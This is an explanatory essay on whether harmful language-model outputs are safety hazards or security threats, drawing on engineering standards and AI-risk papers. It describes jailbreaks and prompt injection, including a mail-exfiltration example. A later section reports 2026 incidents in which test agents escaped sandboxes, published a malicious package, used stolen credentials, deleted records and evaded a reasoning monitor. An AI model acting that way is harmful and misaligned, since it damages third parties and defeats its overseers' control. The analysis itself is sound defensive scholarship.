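# Whether harmful AI model outputs count as safety hazards or security threats

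## The terms, and four outputs to classify

Engineers usually separate the safety of a system from its security. Safety work deals with accidents, in which a machine hurts people or damages its surroundings without anyone wanting it to, while security work deals with attacks. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of civil aviation, where one set of rules covers aircraft facilities and operating procedures and another covers passenger screening, cockpit doors and police on flights.

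Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, do not fit easily into this division. A model can generate text that helps somebody do harm, often after that person has worked to get around its safeguards. That deliberate effort makes the event resemble an attack, but the computers keep running normally, nobody has stolen or deleted anything, and a person must still act on the text. Whether the output is a safety hazard or a security threat depends partly on how those terms are defined, and even specialists use them differently. Britain's product-safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), compiled its *Risk Lexicon* because "risk", "hazard" and "harm" each have several definitions in use.

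### Harm, hazard and risk

The usual reference for safety vocabulary is *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft standards for all kinds of products. It defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether some event triggers the harm, and what chance people have to avoid or limit it.

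*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) criticises writers on AI for often treating "hazard", "risk" and "threat" as interchangeable. In its example, the hazard is that a language model's completions encode bias, which disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. The risk is a rating of that hazard's severity and likelihood. As an illustration, Khlaaf rates the severity "critical", because the bias might lead to physical or mental injury to several people, and the likelihood "occasional", meaning a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten.

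ISO/IEC define *safety* as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The tolerable level is what a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. A safe product may therefore still hurt someone, so ISO/IEC recommend the phrase "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", which sounds like a guarantee. Other definitions exist, such as the one in Electropedia's *safety* entry, which counts only risk "to the outside" of the system.

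Designers also have to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can follow from "readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Standing on a chair to change a light bulb is an example. The definition does not mention motive. *Misuse* on its own means any use that the supplier did not intend, and *malicious misuse* is misuse by someone who means to cause harm.

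### Threat and vulnerability

Information security traditionally starts from three properties that a system ought to keep, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Confidentiality* means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information, including personal information, and *integrity* means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. Both definitions come from US statute by way of the federal standard *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. A loss of *availability* is a disruption of access to information or to an information system, in the same standard's wording as reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004*. Systems can have integrity as well as data. Qi and colleagues say a system has integrity when it performs its intended function free from unauthorised manipulation, and they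 count a language model's refusals among the functions that an attacker can impair.

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. A threat need not be deliberate. A server can go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut, and NIST treats all five as possible causes of the same threat event. Its online glossary lists more than twenty wordings for *threat*, and hardly any of them depend on whether somebody acted on purpose. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that a threat can exploit.

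In ordinary use, though, "threat" nearly always suggests a deliberate act, and there is a practical reason to treat deliberate acts separately from accidents. NIST estimates the likelihood of an accident from historical evidence and other data. For an attacker, it looks at intent, capability and choice of target, and it warns that attackers adapt. Unlike a frayed cable, an attacker may respond to a new safeguard by waiting, choosing a softer target, spending more, or changing method.

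### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A developer builds a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, and acquires a wide range of abilities, including some the developer doesn't want. In fine-tuning, people write example answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of its answers, and the developer uses their preferences as a reward signal for further training. Qi and colleagues describe how vendors teach refusal: they collect a large set of forbidden requests and train the model to be less likely to answer them. The developer can then add a *system prompt* (standing instructions that precede the user's input), filters that classify inputs and outputs and can cut off an exchange, and monitoring that leads to account bans. All of these are *safeguards*, measures meant to stop the model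 from giving harmful help.

Refusal training does not reliably remove the underlying ability, and people can sometimes recover it. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last, because experience shows that even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated". Refusals and filters look much more like guards than like safe design. The nearest equivalent to safe design would be to remove dangerous material from the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for NIST, lists this among the available defences but adds that it may make the model worse at generalising and at recognising harmful content.

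A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should have blocked. The person doing it is a user with the same access as everyone else.

In *prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read on a user's behalf, such as a web page or a document, and the model then acts against that user. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a web page can function as a command. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use the unqualified term for a wider class that includes some attacks by users themselves. Under the narrower meaning, prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the user, whereas a jailbreaker is a user who gets what he asked for.

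### Outputs A to D

Output A is a wrong drug dose. A user asks an assistant how much of a medicine to take, trusts the answer, and takes that amount. In Guide 51's terms, the hazard is the model's tendency to state false doses, the exposure is the user's reliance on the answer, and the harm is the poisoning. Qi and colleagues discuss medical advice as a case of using a model outside its proper context. They wrote that, as of 2024, nobody had developed or rigorously tested ChatGPT as a professional medical service, and that many ordinary users did not know this. Vassilev and colleagues leave plain inaccuracy out of their taxonomy because no adversary is involved.

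Output B is working attack code, which a user jailbreaks a model to get and intends to run against other people's computers. This is plainly malicious misuse, but it does not fit easily under the traditional security properties, because the user has not read anyone's secrets or brought down the service. Vassilev and colleagues address this by adding a fourth attacker goal, "misuse enablement", to the violation of availability, integrity and privacy. It covers deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use, whatever the misuse.

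Output C is self-harm content. A person in distress asks for it, is refused, and keeps talking until the model produces it. The technique may be hard to distinguish from B's, since in both cases the main user gets past a refusal through conversation. But the user in C is threatening nobody else, may not think of the conversation as an attack, and fits what ISO/IEC call a *vulnerable consumer*, someone at greater risk from a product because of age, literacy, or physical or mental condition. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area between adversarial and non-adversarial use, and mention casual users who feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for amusement, as happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. C is harder to classify than those cases because the person who gets around the safeguard is also the person it was meant to protect.

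Output D is a leak. An assistant with access to a user's mail reads a web page where an attacker has planted an instruction, and it sends the mail to the attacker. Qi and colleagues cite a similar real case from 2024, in which an indirect prompt injection caused Amazon's business assistant Q to generate links that, once clicked, sent the chat history to an attacker's server. D is clearly a loss of confidentiality, but it is less clearly a harm in the sense of Guide 51, since leaked mail neither physically injures anyone nor damages property. Counting it as a harm requires a broader definition that includes other protected interests, such as privacy.

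| Output | Does anyone act on purpose to cause it? | Who? | Who suffers the harm? | Is the content false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong drug dose | No | Nobody | The user | Yes |
| B. Attack code | Yes | The user | Other people | No, the code works |
| C. Self-harm content | Yes, but not to hurt others | The user | The user | Not necessarily |
| D. Leaked mail | Yes | An outsider | The user, and perhaps correspondents | No, the mail is genuine |

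The columns group the outputs differently. Purpose separates A from B, C and D, whereas the victim separates B from the other three. Greater accuracy would fix A but not B, which is harmful because the code works.

### What hangs on the label

The label determines which method an organisation applies. A hazard calls for *hazard analysis*, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, with a rating of each. A threat calls for a *threat model*, which states what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker can do. Khlaaf thinks threat modelling is generally the wrong way to measure the harms an AI system poses, because its purpose is to protect the system from its surroundings. The method also affects how much protection counts as enough. Safety engineers can stop once the remaining risk is tolerable, so a very low rate of wrong doses could conceivably be acceptable. Qi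 and colleagues explain that this reasoning fails against an attacker, because a failure that would happen by accident one time in a million may happen every time for someone who controls what triggers it. Security researchers therefore reason from the worst case, because one successful attack can largely discredit a defence.

The label also affects who handles the problem. A wrong dose needs people who understand medicine and how patients use advice, while a planted instruction needs engineers who can limit what the assistant may do with a mailbox, and the two are usually reported through different channels. Guidance documents are also divided this way. IEC's *Guidelines for safety related risk assessment and risk reduction* leaves the safety implications of cyberattacks to a separate guide. Such divisions can leave problems unaddressed. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to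 issue guidance to make sure that medical device makers considered cybersecurity, although a risk-management framework for safety was already in place. The distinction may also affect legal liability. Qi and colleagues suggest that in the United States a company with no safeguards could be liable when its model's failure leads to harm, whereas a company that followed best practice might not be if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards, because the bypass could break the chain of causation. They also note that there is no settled best practice for stopping such bypasses, which gives the developer another argument against liability.

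## Three ways to separate safety from security

Dictionaries and translations can't settle which label fits an output. Spiekermann points out that German, Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish each use one word for both ideas (*Sicherheit*, *seguridad*, *segurança*, *säkerhet*). French has two words, but their meanings shift between industries. The French notice for Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* uses *sécurité* for the risks inherent in dangerous industries and *sûreté* for threats from outside. A glossary from the engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur also defines *sûreté* as protection against terrorism and other malicious acts, except in nuclear safety, where it covers accident prevention.

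Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared the definitions of safety and security used for power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. They focused on critical infrastructure, where several engineering disciplines work on one system and a misunderstanding early in the design can waste time and leave some risks unaddressed.

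Writers on AI have proposed three criteria that depend less on local usage. One is whether anybody intended the harm. Another is whether the harm runs from the system to the world or the reverse. The most recent is by whose standard something has gone wrong. All three give the same label to the wrong drug dose (output A), but not to the attack code (output B).

### Intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate accidents from attacks. They define an AI system as safe if it avoids unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and as secure if it is resilient to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem requires an adversary, something of value and a weakness to exploit. In a lecture of the same name, Lin (2025) added that a world without malicious intent would not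 need security. The nuclear industry draws a similar line. In the definitions Berg (2014) quotes, nuclear safety means proper operation and the prevention of accidents, while nuclear security deals with theft, sabotage and other malicious acts.

Lin and colleagues explain the idea with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice uses a public formula to compute a short number from it, the checksum *S* = CRC(*m*), and sends *S* along with *m*. Bob receives a message *m′*, which may differ from *m*, computes CRC(*m′*), and accepts the message only if the result equals *S*.

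A toy formula shows why this works against noise. Suppose the message is 417 and the checksum is the last digit of the sum of its digits. Since 4 + 1 + 7 = 12, Alice sends 417 with the checksum 2. If noise turns the 1 into a 5, Bob gets 457, whose digits add up to 16. He computes a checksum of 6, which does not match the 2, so he rejects the message.

Suppose Eve controls the line and wants Bob to read 917. She also knows the formula. The digits of 917 add up to 17, so she sends 917 with the checksum 7, and Bob accepts it. A 32-bit checksum would let random garbling through only about once in four billion times, but it would not stop Eve, who can compute it as easily as Alice can. Alice needs a *message authentication code*, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Without the key, Eve cannot produce a valid code for 917, and the code she intercepted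 fits only 417.

Noise and Eve might change the same digit, so the damage to the message does not show which defence Alice needed. But Eve's malice may not be the reason Alice needs a different defence against her. Eve beats the checksum because she can observe it and adapt to it, and she could do the same as a prank. The authentication code is a security measure that would also catch accidental noise, but it requires managing a secret key.

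Lin and colleagues give examples nearly identical to the drug dose (output A) and the attack code (output B). Their example of a safety problem is a model that gives incorrect medical advice, because of gaps in its training data, to a user who relies on it. Their "prime example" of a security problem is an attacker who makes a model bypass its filters and write malicious code. The leaked mail (output D) is also a security problem, because an outsider planted the instruction. The same text can fall into either category depending on its cause. In Lin's lecture, dangerous medical advice is a safety issue when it results from a hallucination and a security issue when it results from a jailbreak. Lin recommends better training for the former, and input validation and filtering for the latter.

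The self-harm content (output C) is harder to classify. The user deliberately gets past a refusal, which looks like an attack, but Lin and colleagues count harm under foreseeable, non-hostile use as a safety matter, and this user is not hostile to anyone else. A distressed person who keeps rephrasing a request also has no obvious place on the spectrum in Lin's lecture, which runs from hardware failures through design flaws and negligence to the exploitation of known bugs and targeted attacks.

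Usefully, the intent test lets a safeguard be graded separately against accidents and against attacks. Qi and colleagues argue that refusal training reduces accidental harm, although people sometimes dismiss it altogether because jailbreaks defeat it. They compare it with image classifiers, where a defence that attackers have beaten can still make the classifier much more reliable on pictures with ordinary blur or noise.

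The main objection is that "intent" can refer to an act or to its result. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, Karanikas (2018) rejects the intention behind the act as a criterion, because many accidents begin with somebody deliberately doing something that later turns out to be wrong. The user in A, for example, takes the dose on purpose. Karanikas thinks the intention behind the outcome works better. He attributes this criterion to an early paper, *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992) by Burns, McDermid and Dobson, which he summarizes as classifying an event by whether its adverse consequences were intentional.

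That version handles A well, since nobody meant to poison anyone. It gives an odd result for C, because the case would become a security matter if the user means to hurt himself, which is when he most needs help. Practice does not always follow the outcome version either. Karanikas finds it strange that investigators treated the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 as a safety event, although the co-pilot caused it deliberately. He also cites the engineering company ABB, which counts unwanted penetration of a system as a security problem whatever the motive. NIST's definition of a threat similarly includes mistakes and power cuts.

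### Direction

Khlaaf separates safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety work prevents a system from harming its environment, meaning people, nature or property, while security work prevents the environment from harming the system. She describes the dangers to the system as "often" adversarial, so a danger with no adversary, such as a flood in a data centre, could also count as a security problem. Qi and colleagues describe the traditional aims of the two fields in the same way.

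B is a safety problem by this test, because the code goes out from the model and damages other people's computers. The user's motive does not change the direction of the harm, and it does not matter that the model did exactly what the user asked. Khlaaf stresses that in system safety engineering, a system that meets its specification can still cause harm. Her example is an automated car that has to move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do this and still endanger the driver behind, so a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

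Khlaaf applies the same reasoning to "red teaming". In cybersecurity, the term means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use it to mean probing a model until it produces something harmful, which they then train it not to repeat. Khlaaf regards this as exploring safety, because it looks for harms the model may cause and does not measure how ready the model is to resist an adversary. She suggests calling it boundary testing or stress testing.

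The definitions in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lead to a similar result. The report counts avoiding "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of a system's safety and limits security to resilience against technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Lin and colleagues quote these definitions and consider them broad.

A and C are clearly safety problems under the direction test, because the harm in both cases reaches the user. D depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system includes both the assistant and the mailbox it can open, an outsider has reached into it and taken something, which is a security failure. If the system is only the language model, the mailbox is part of its surroundings and the model has harmed them, which is a safety failure. Most engineers would probably draw the wider boundary, because the assistant's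 access to the mail makes the attack worth trying.

Karanikas raises this difficulty about boundaries in general and makes two further objections. Attackers may already be inside the system, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984. The environment can also start a safety event, as it did in the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, which then did enormous damage to the environment.

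A single incident can also involve harm in both directions. Qi and colleagues, citing Burns, McDermid and Dobson on how safety and security interact, describe a chain in which an adversary compromises a protected property of a system, the system behaves abnormally, and people or property are harmed. The first step is a security failure, and the final harm is a safety matter. Lin and colleagues give the example of a hijacked car that crashes. B has the same structure if the model's refusals count as a protected property. The direction test then gives a different answer for each link, and someone still has to decide which link determines how the incident is classified. Khlaaf's own solution is to treat a threat as one type of hazard and include threat modelling in a larger safety assessment. This is reasonable if the concern is harm to people, but it makes security a part of safety rather than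 its opposite.

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet's SEMA framework (system, environment, malicious, accidental) uses both intent and direction. As Karanikas summarises it, a security risk is malicious, comes from the environment and may affect the system, while a safety risk is accidental, comes from the system and may affect the environment. A meets both criteria for a safety risk, and D, with the mailbox inside the system, meets both for a security risk. B has one feature of each, because it is malicious but the harm falls on the environment. This helps explain why careful people can disagree about B without either side having made a mistake.

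### Standard of judgement

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) distinguishes safety from security by the standard used to judge when something has gone wrong. For safety, the standard is the level of risk that society tolerates, as in ISO/IEC Guide 51. For security, he uses a definition common in computing. The system's owner writes a *security policy*, which divides the system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones. A *breach* is any entry into an unauthorised state, and a *security mechanism* is whatever enforces the policy.

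He also says that safety concerns the whole system, including its users and their foreseeable misuse of it, whereas security measures operate at a boundary, often around a single component. He adds that safety work can stop when risk is tolerable, but work against an adversary who adapts can stop only at acceptance criteria that the owner chooses. British practice gives some support to separate standards. Menon and Vidalis report that safety in the United Kingdom follows the principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", and that cybersecurity operates in a very different regulatory and risk-assessment environment.

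Singhal illustrates the difference with a gun locked in a safe that only its owner can open. The gun is secure because nobody unauthorised can use it, but whether people are safe from being shot also depends on law, liability, training and social norms. He applies this distinction to AI companies' safety frameworks, which he considers closer to security than to safety.

Under this test, B is a security matter because the developer prohibits such code and the user has put the model into a state the policy does not authorise. C is a breach for the same reason. D breaches the rules about who may read the mail. A may break no rule. If the developer allows its assistant to discuss medicines, the only remaining standard is whether society would tolerate the resulting number of poisonings, which is a question of safety.

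| Output | Intent | Direction | Standard of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong drug dose | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| B. Attack code | Security | Safety | Security, as a breach of the developer's policy |
| C. Self-harm content | Probably safety, as the user is not hostile | Safety | Security, as a breach of the developer's policy |
| D. Leaked mail | Security | Security, if the mailbox is part of the system | Security |

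The answers in the last column are not final. A breach of policy can also contribute to a risk that society does not tolerate, so both of Singhal's questions apply to B. One can ask whether the user breached the developer's policy and whether the model leaves other people facing an acceptable risk of attack, and the answers may differ. If the developer let vetted security testers obtain working attack code, giving the same output to one of them would no longer be a breach, but the danger to everyone else would depend on how well the vetting worked. Singhal accepts that the same behaviour can violate one policy and be permitted under another. He presents his contrasts as tools for analysing company frameworks and does not claim that they are fixed borders between disciplines. He also notes that engineers can build security across a whole system.

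The safety half of the test requires defining a tolerable level of risk. Khlaaf considers this hard to do for AI, because the failures of large models are novel and nobody can quantify them the way engineers quantify failures of control equipment. The security half relies on a policy, which at least exists in writing. An organisation that adopts Singhal's test may therefore find the security question much easier to answer and neglect the safety question, which is roughly what Singhal accuses the AI companies of doing.

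### People who break a model for fun

The curious users in Qi and colleagues' grey area are hard to classify under any of the three criteria. Qi and colleagues contrast them with gradient-based attacks, which are clearly adversarial. In these attacks, software calculates how changes to the input would affect the model's output and searches for text that gets past its refusals. A casual user, by contrast, might talk a model into explaining how to build a bomb for amusement and then do nothing with the answer.

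The intent test gives no firm answer here, because the user meant to get past the refusal but did not mean to hurt anyone. The developer cannot tell what he meant since, as Singhal remarks about models, nothing in the system can independently establish a user's intent beyond what he types. The same words might come from a bored student or from someone with the means to act on the output. If the label depends on motive, the developer often cannot assign it until harm has occurred, and perhaps not even then.

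The motive may not matter much to the choice of defence, though. The curious user reads each refusal and tries another wording, so he adapts just as Eve does, and a filter that blocks only yesterday's phrasing will fail against him too. The checksum example therefore supports preparing for an adversary wherever somebody can observe the safeguard and try again, which is slightly different from the rule Lin and colleagues draw from it. By this rule, C also requires a robust safeguard, although nobody should treat the distressed user as an enemy.

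Under the direction test, the prank gets the opposite label to B. No harm has reached the world, so there is no safety failure, and the only possible damage is to the model's refusals. This bears on a dispute about whether jailbreaks matter. Critics say the bomb instructions people extract are naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues answer that a broken safeguard is a security failure even while the resulting hazard is moderate, and that studying it now helps prepare for more capable models.

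The prank is a breach by Singhal's standard. This is the clearest of the three verdicts, and the developer can reach it from the transcript alone. However, it does not show how much the breach matters, since a useless recipe and a usable one may violate the same rule.

### Break-ins without an attacker

In 2026 several AI models broke into real organisations, though nobody had wanted them to. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated test environment. McKerchar writes in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that OpenAI's test agent reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic described three cases involving its Claude models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth case and revised its explanation of the others in *An alignment assessment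 of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of the same name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped once it recognised that they were real.

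Lin and colleagues would presumably classify this as a safety matter, because the adversaries they list are hackers, criminal groups, states and malicious insiders, and they count misaligned objectives among the non-malicious causes of failure. The affected organisations might disagree, since an intruder had used stolen credentials in their systems. One could apply the intent test to the model instead, but Anthropic's experience shows how difficult it is to determine what a model intended. In July the company judged the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

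Anthropic revised its explanation after experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points within the recorded run, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified its actions. The intent test has only two categories, accident and malice, and recklessness fits neither.

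The direction test requires deciding whose system is in question. Anthropic can correctly and usefully call what happened a safety failure, because its own system harmed the outside world, while the organisations can just as correctly and usefully call it a security failure, because the harm to their systems came from outside. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI case more a containment story than an attacker story, and says that decades-old fundamentals of cybersecurity still decide the outcome. But containment is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

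Singhal's standard also gives two answers, depending on whose policy applies. The outside organisations had authorised none of this, so under their policies it was a breach. The exercise's own policy was less clear, because none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. This fits Singhal's view that a model which "goes rogue" has often reached a situation that the people who set its limits did not foresee. That explanation fits Opus 4.7 best, because the model went ahead much less often when Anthropic reran parts of its incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5's persistence is harder to explain by a gap in the instructions.

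The incidents are also evidence against the idea that labelling a problem as safety or security leads to one set of remedies. Lin and colleagues would assign safety problems to people who work on training and alignment, and security problems to people who build defences against attackers. Anthropic found that isolating the test environment would have prevented these incidents, and that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 to block cyberattacks would have stopped the three it studied in depth. It also found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. One of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning also led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

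## Deliberate attack in the safety standards for machines

Makers of industrial plant, cars and aircraft had to deal with deliberate attacks on their products long before chat assistants existed. Most of their safety standards leave such attacks to a separate security standard, but they differ on where safety ends and security begins, and on how work passes from one standard to the other.

### Foreseeable misuse and malicious misuse

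Guide 51's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse does not mention motive, but the rest of the guide is clearly about ordinary users. ISO/IEC warn that a supplier may feel a customer is using the product wrongly, but say designers should account for known, predictable behaviour anyway. Standards for particular products have had to decide whether motive matters, and several exclude malicious misuse.

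ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers driver-assistance and self-driving functions, has the most precise wording. A note to its definition of misuse excludes deliberate alterations to the system and use "with the intention to cause harm". *Direct misuse* can itself trigger dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car fails to react to a stop sign. *Indirect misuse* makes an accident harder to avoid or more severe, as when a driver falls asleep while supervising the car or a passenger unbuckles the seat belt. ISO adds that misuse can result from overconfidence in a system, as it does for the user in output A.

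Someone can misuse a product on purpose without wishing anyone harm. A driver who uses a motorway function in a town may know that it is meant for motorways. Another version of the definition, in the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's entry for *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, notes that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". ISO 21448, however, also excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls *feature abuse*. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel to defeat a hands-on check would probably count as feature abuse, even if the driver only wants to rest his arms.

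The user in output C is similarly hard to classify. He gets past a refusal on purpose and may intend to harm himself, an intent that ISO 21448 does not explicitly include or exclude. Guide 51 fits his case better, because it is readily predictable that some people in distress will keep asking after a refusal.

ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, excludes malicious acts on legal grounds. *Safety of Machinery* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' publication of ISO's guidance on the subject, argues that sabotage and spying are criminal acts outside the safety laws for machine makers, and therefore outside the standards that support those laws. Under this guidance, cyberattacks do not count as reasonably foreseeable misuse. This exclusion is more a decision about responsibility than a prediction that attacks are unlikely, because the same document describes them as an increasing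 threat.

The ordinary risk assessment covers a technician who mistakenly sets a machine's speed too high, but not an intruder who does so on purpose, although the worker beside the machine is in the same danger. The guidance still advises manufacturers to consider attacks once they have finished the safety assessment. It recommends checking the resulting safeguards for weaknesses, starting with whether the machine needs a network connection at all. A later specification, *Safety of machinery* (2023), is about malicious actions against a machine's safety controls, but it excludes physical tampering such as rewiring.

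### Handing over to security engineers

IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, requires engineers to determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances. The 2010 edition lists "malevolent or unauthorised action" among these, along with faults and foreseeable misuse. If engineers find that an attack is reasonably foreseeable, they should carry out a security threats analysis. If they identify threats, they should also carry out a vulnerability analysis and use it to specify security requirements. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces these clauses.

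In international standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. IEC 61508 uses "shall" for considering attackers when looking for hazards, but only "should" for the analyses that follow. It sets no requirements for security policies or services, and refers readers for guidance to IEC 62443, a separate series on industrial cybersecurity.

The same chapter uses a chemical reactor to explain how an intruder can affect safety. An intruder can create a hazard by letting in too much of a reactant, so that the reactor overheats. He can also make a known hazard more frequent. If engineers expected overheating at most once a year and he causes it daily, the reactor may wear out early and the safety analysis may no longer be valid. He can also disable the protection, for example by blocking the temperature readings that should trigger the control system to close the inlet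 and open the vents.

The chapter concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to make a system more secure. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, is stricter. It requires a security risk assessment covering both attacks and human error, and a design that withstands the risks identified. The chapter considers even this inadequate against weaknesses that the think tank Chatham House reported at nuclear power plants in 2015. Operators had charged phones from control-room computers, and in 1992 a contractor's infected computer had passed malware to a plant through a protected remote connection. The criticism of IEC 61508 is convincing, but the chapter leaves the detailed comparison with these cases to the reader. Its specific complaint about IEC 61511 is only that the standard requires access controls without guidance on who should have access.

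Carmakers use separate standards for malfunctions, inadequate functions and attacks. ISO (2018) limits ISO 26262 to hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers cars in which nothing has malfunctioned but the function is inadequate, for example because the specification omits an uncommon road sign. ISO considers such inadequacies particularly relevant to machine learning. Output A is a similar case, since a model can state a wrong dose while all its software runs correctly. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and assigns attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434.

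That standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2021), defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions to realise a *threat scenario*. A threat scenario is something that could compromise an asset's cybersecurity properties, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability, and so lead to damage. The damage must involve a vehicle or one of its functions and affect a road user. ISO/SAE express risk in terms of the attack's feasibility and impact, whereas the two safety standards use the probability and severity of harm. An engineer can estimate how hard it would be to forge a command, for example, without knowing how many people will try.

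ISO 26262's requirements for a safety culture include effective communication with related disciplines such as cybersecurity (Ward, 2019, *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*). An annex describes where safety and security work might interact, but it is informative and sets no requirements.

Aviation also has a separate process for intentional unauthorised electronic interaction with an aircraft. Manufacturers follow this airworthiness security process, specified in the industry document DO-326A, alongside the usual safety assessment of the aircraft's systems.

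In nuclear power the separation extends to international law. Qi and colleagues describe how governments treated safety and security separately in negotiations and treaties, so the two fields developed different legal frameworks, policies and ways of sharing information. Secrecy is probably one reason. Publishing the details of an accident helps other operators avoid it, but publishing a security weakness may also help an attacker. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the two communities would benefit from collaborating more.

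### A braking command, corrupted and forged

Suppose a car is crossing a junction and its planning computer sends the brake controller a command not to brake, but the controller receives a request for full braking. The car stops, and the one behind hits it. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* notes that falsified data could trigger an automated vehicle's emergency brake, and that the centre of a junction could be a hazardous place to stop. A sudden stop like this can fall under any of the three car standards, depending on its cause.

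| Why the car brakes | Standard | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| A fault corrupts the command | ISO 26262 | A checksum on each message |
| The car's software takes a road sign for a vehicle ahead | ISO 21448 | Better recognition, or a second sensor |
| An intruder forges the command | ISO/SAE 21434 | An authentication code that depends on a secret key |

To illustrate the first defence, suppose that faults corrupt one brake message every 10,000 hours and that a 16-bit checksum misses one corrupted message in 65,536. A corrupted command will then reach the brakes about once in 655 million hours, which may well be tolerable. But the calculation doesn't apply to an intruder who, like Eve in the earlier example, computes a valid checksum for every forged message. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial communication, acknowledges in one of its safety specifications that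 the document contains no measures against malevolent attacks and that anyone who uses it has to provide a secure environment separately.

Since the late 2000s and early 2010s, researchers have tried to analyse the corrupted and forged commands together, although engineers could treat them as separate problems for different departments. Two approaches to analysing them together have become well known.

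### Security-informed safety

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) starts from the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety case divides a broad claim about the system into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants, and AI developers have begun to write them too.

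Bloomfield and colleagues argue that attackers do not alter a system's hazards but do change the judgement of how likely each hazard is to lead to an accident. An attack is therefore one more cause of a known hazard. They go back through the safety case, ask how an attacker might affect each claim, look for security controls that could support it, check what those controls would do to the design, and then repeat the process.

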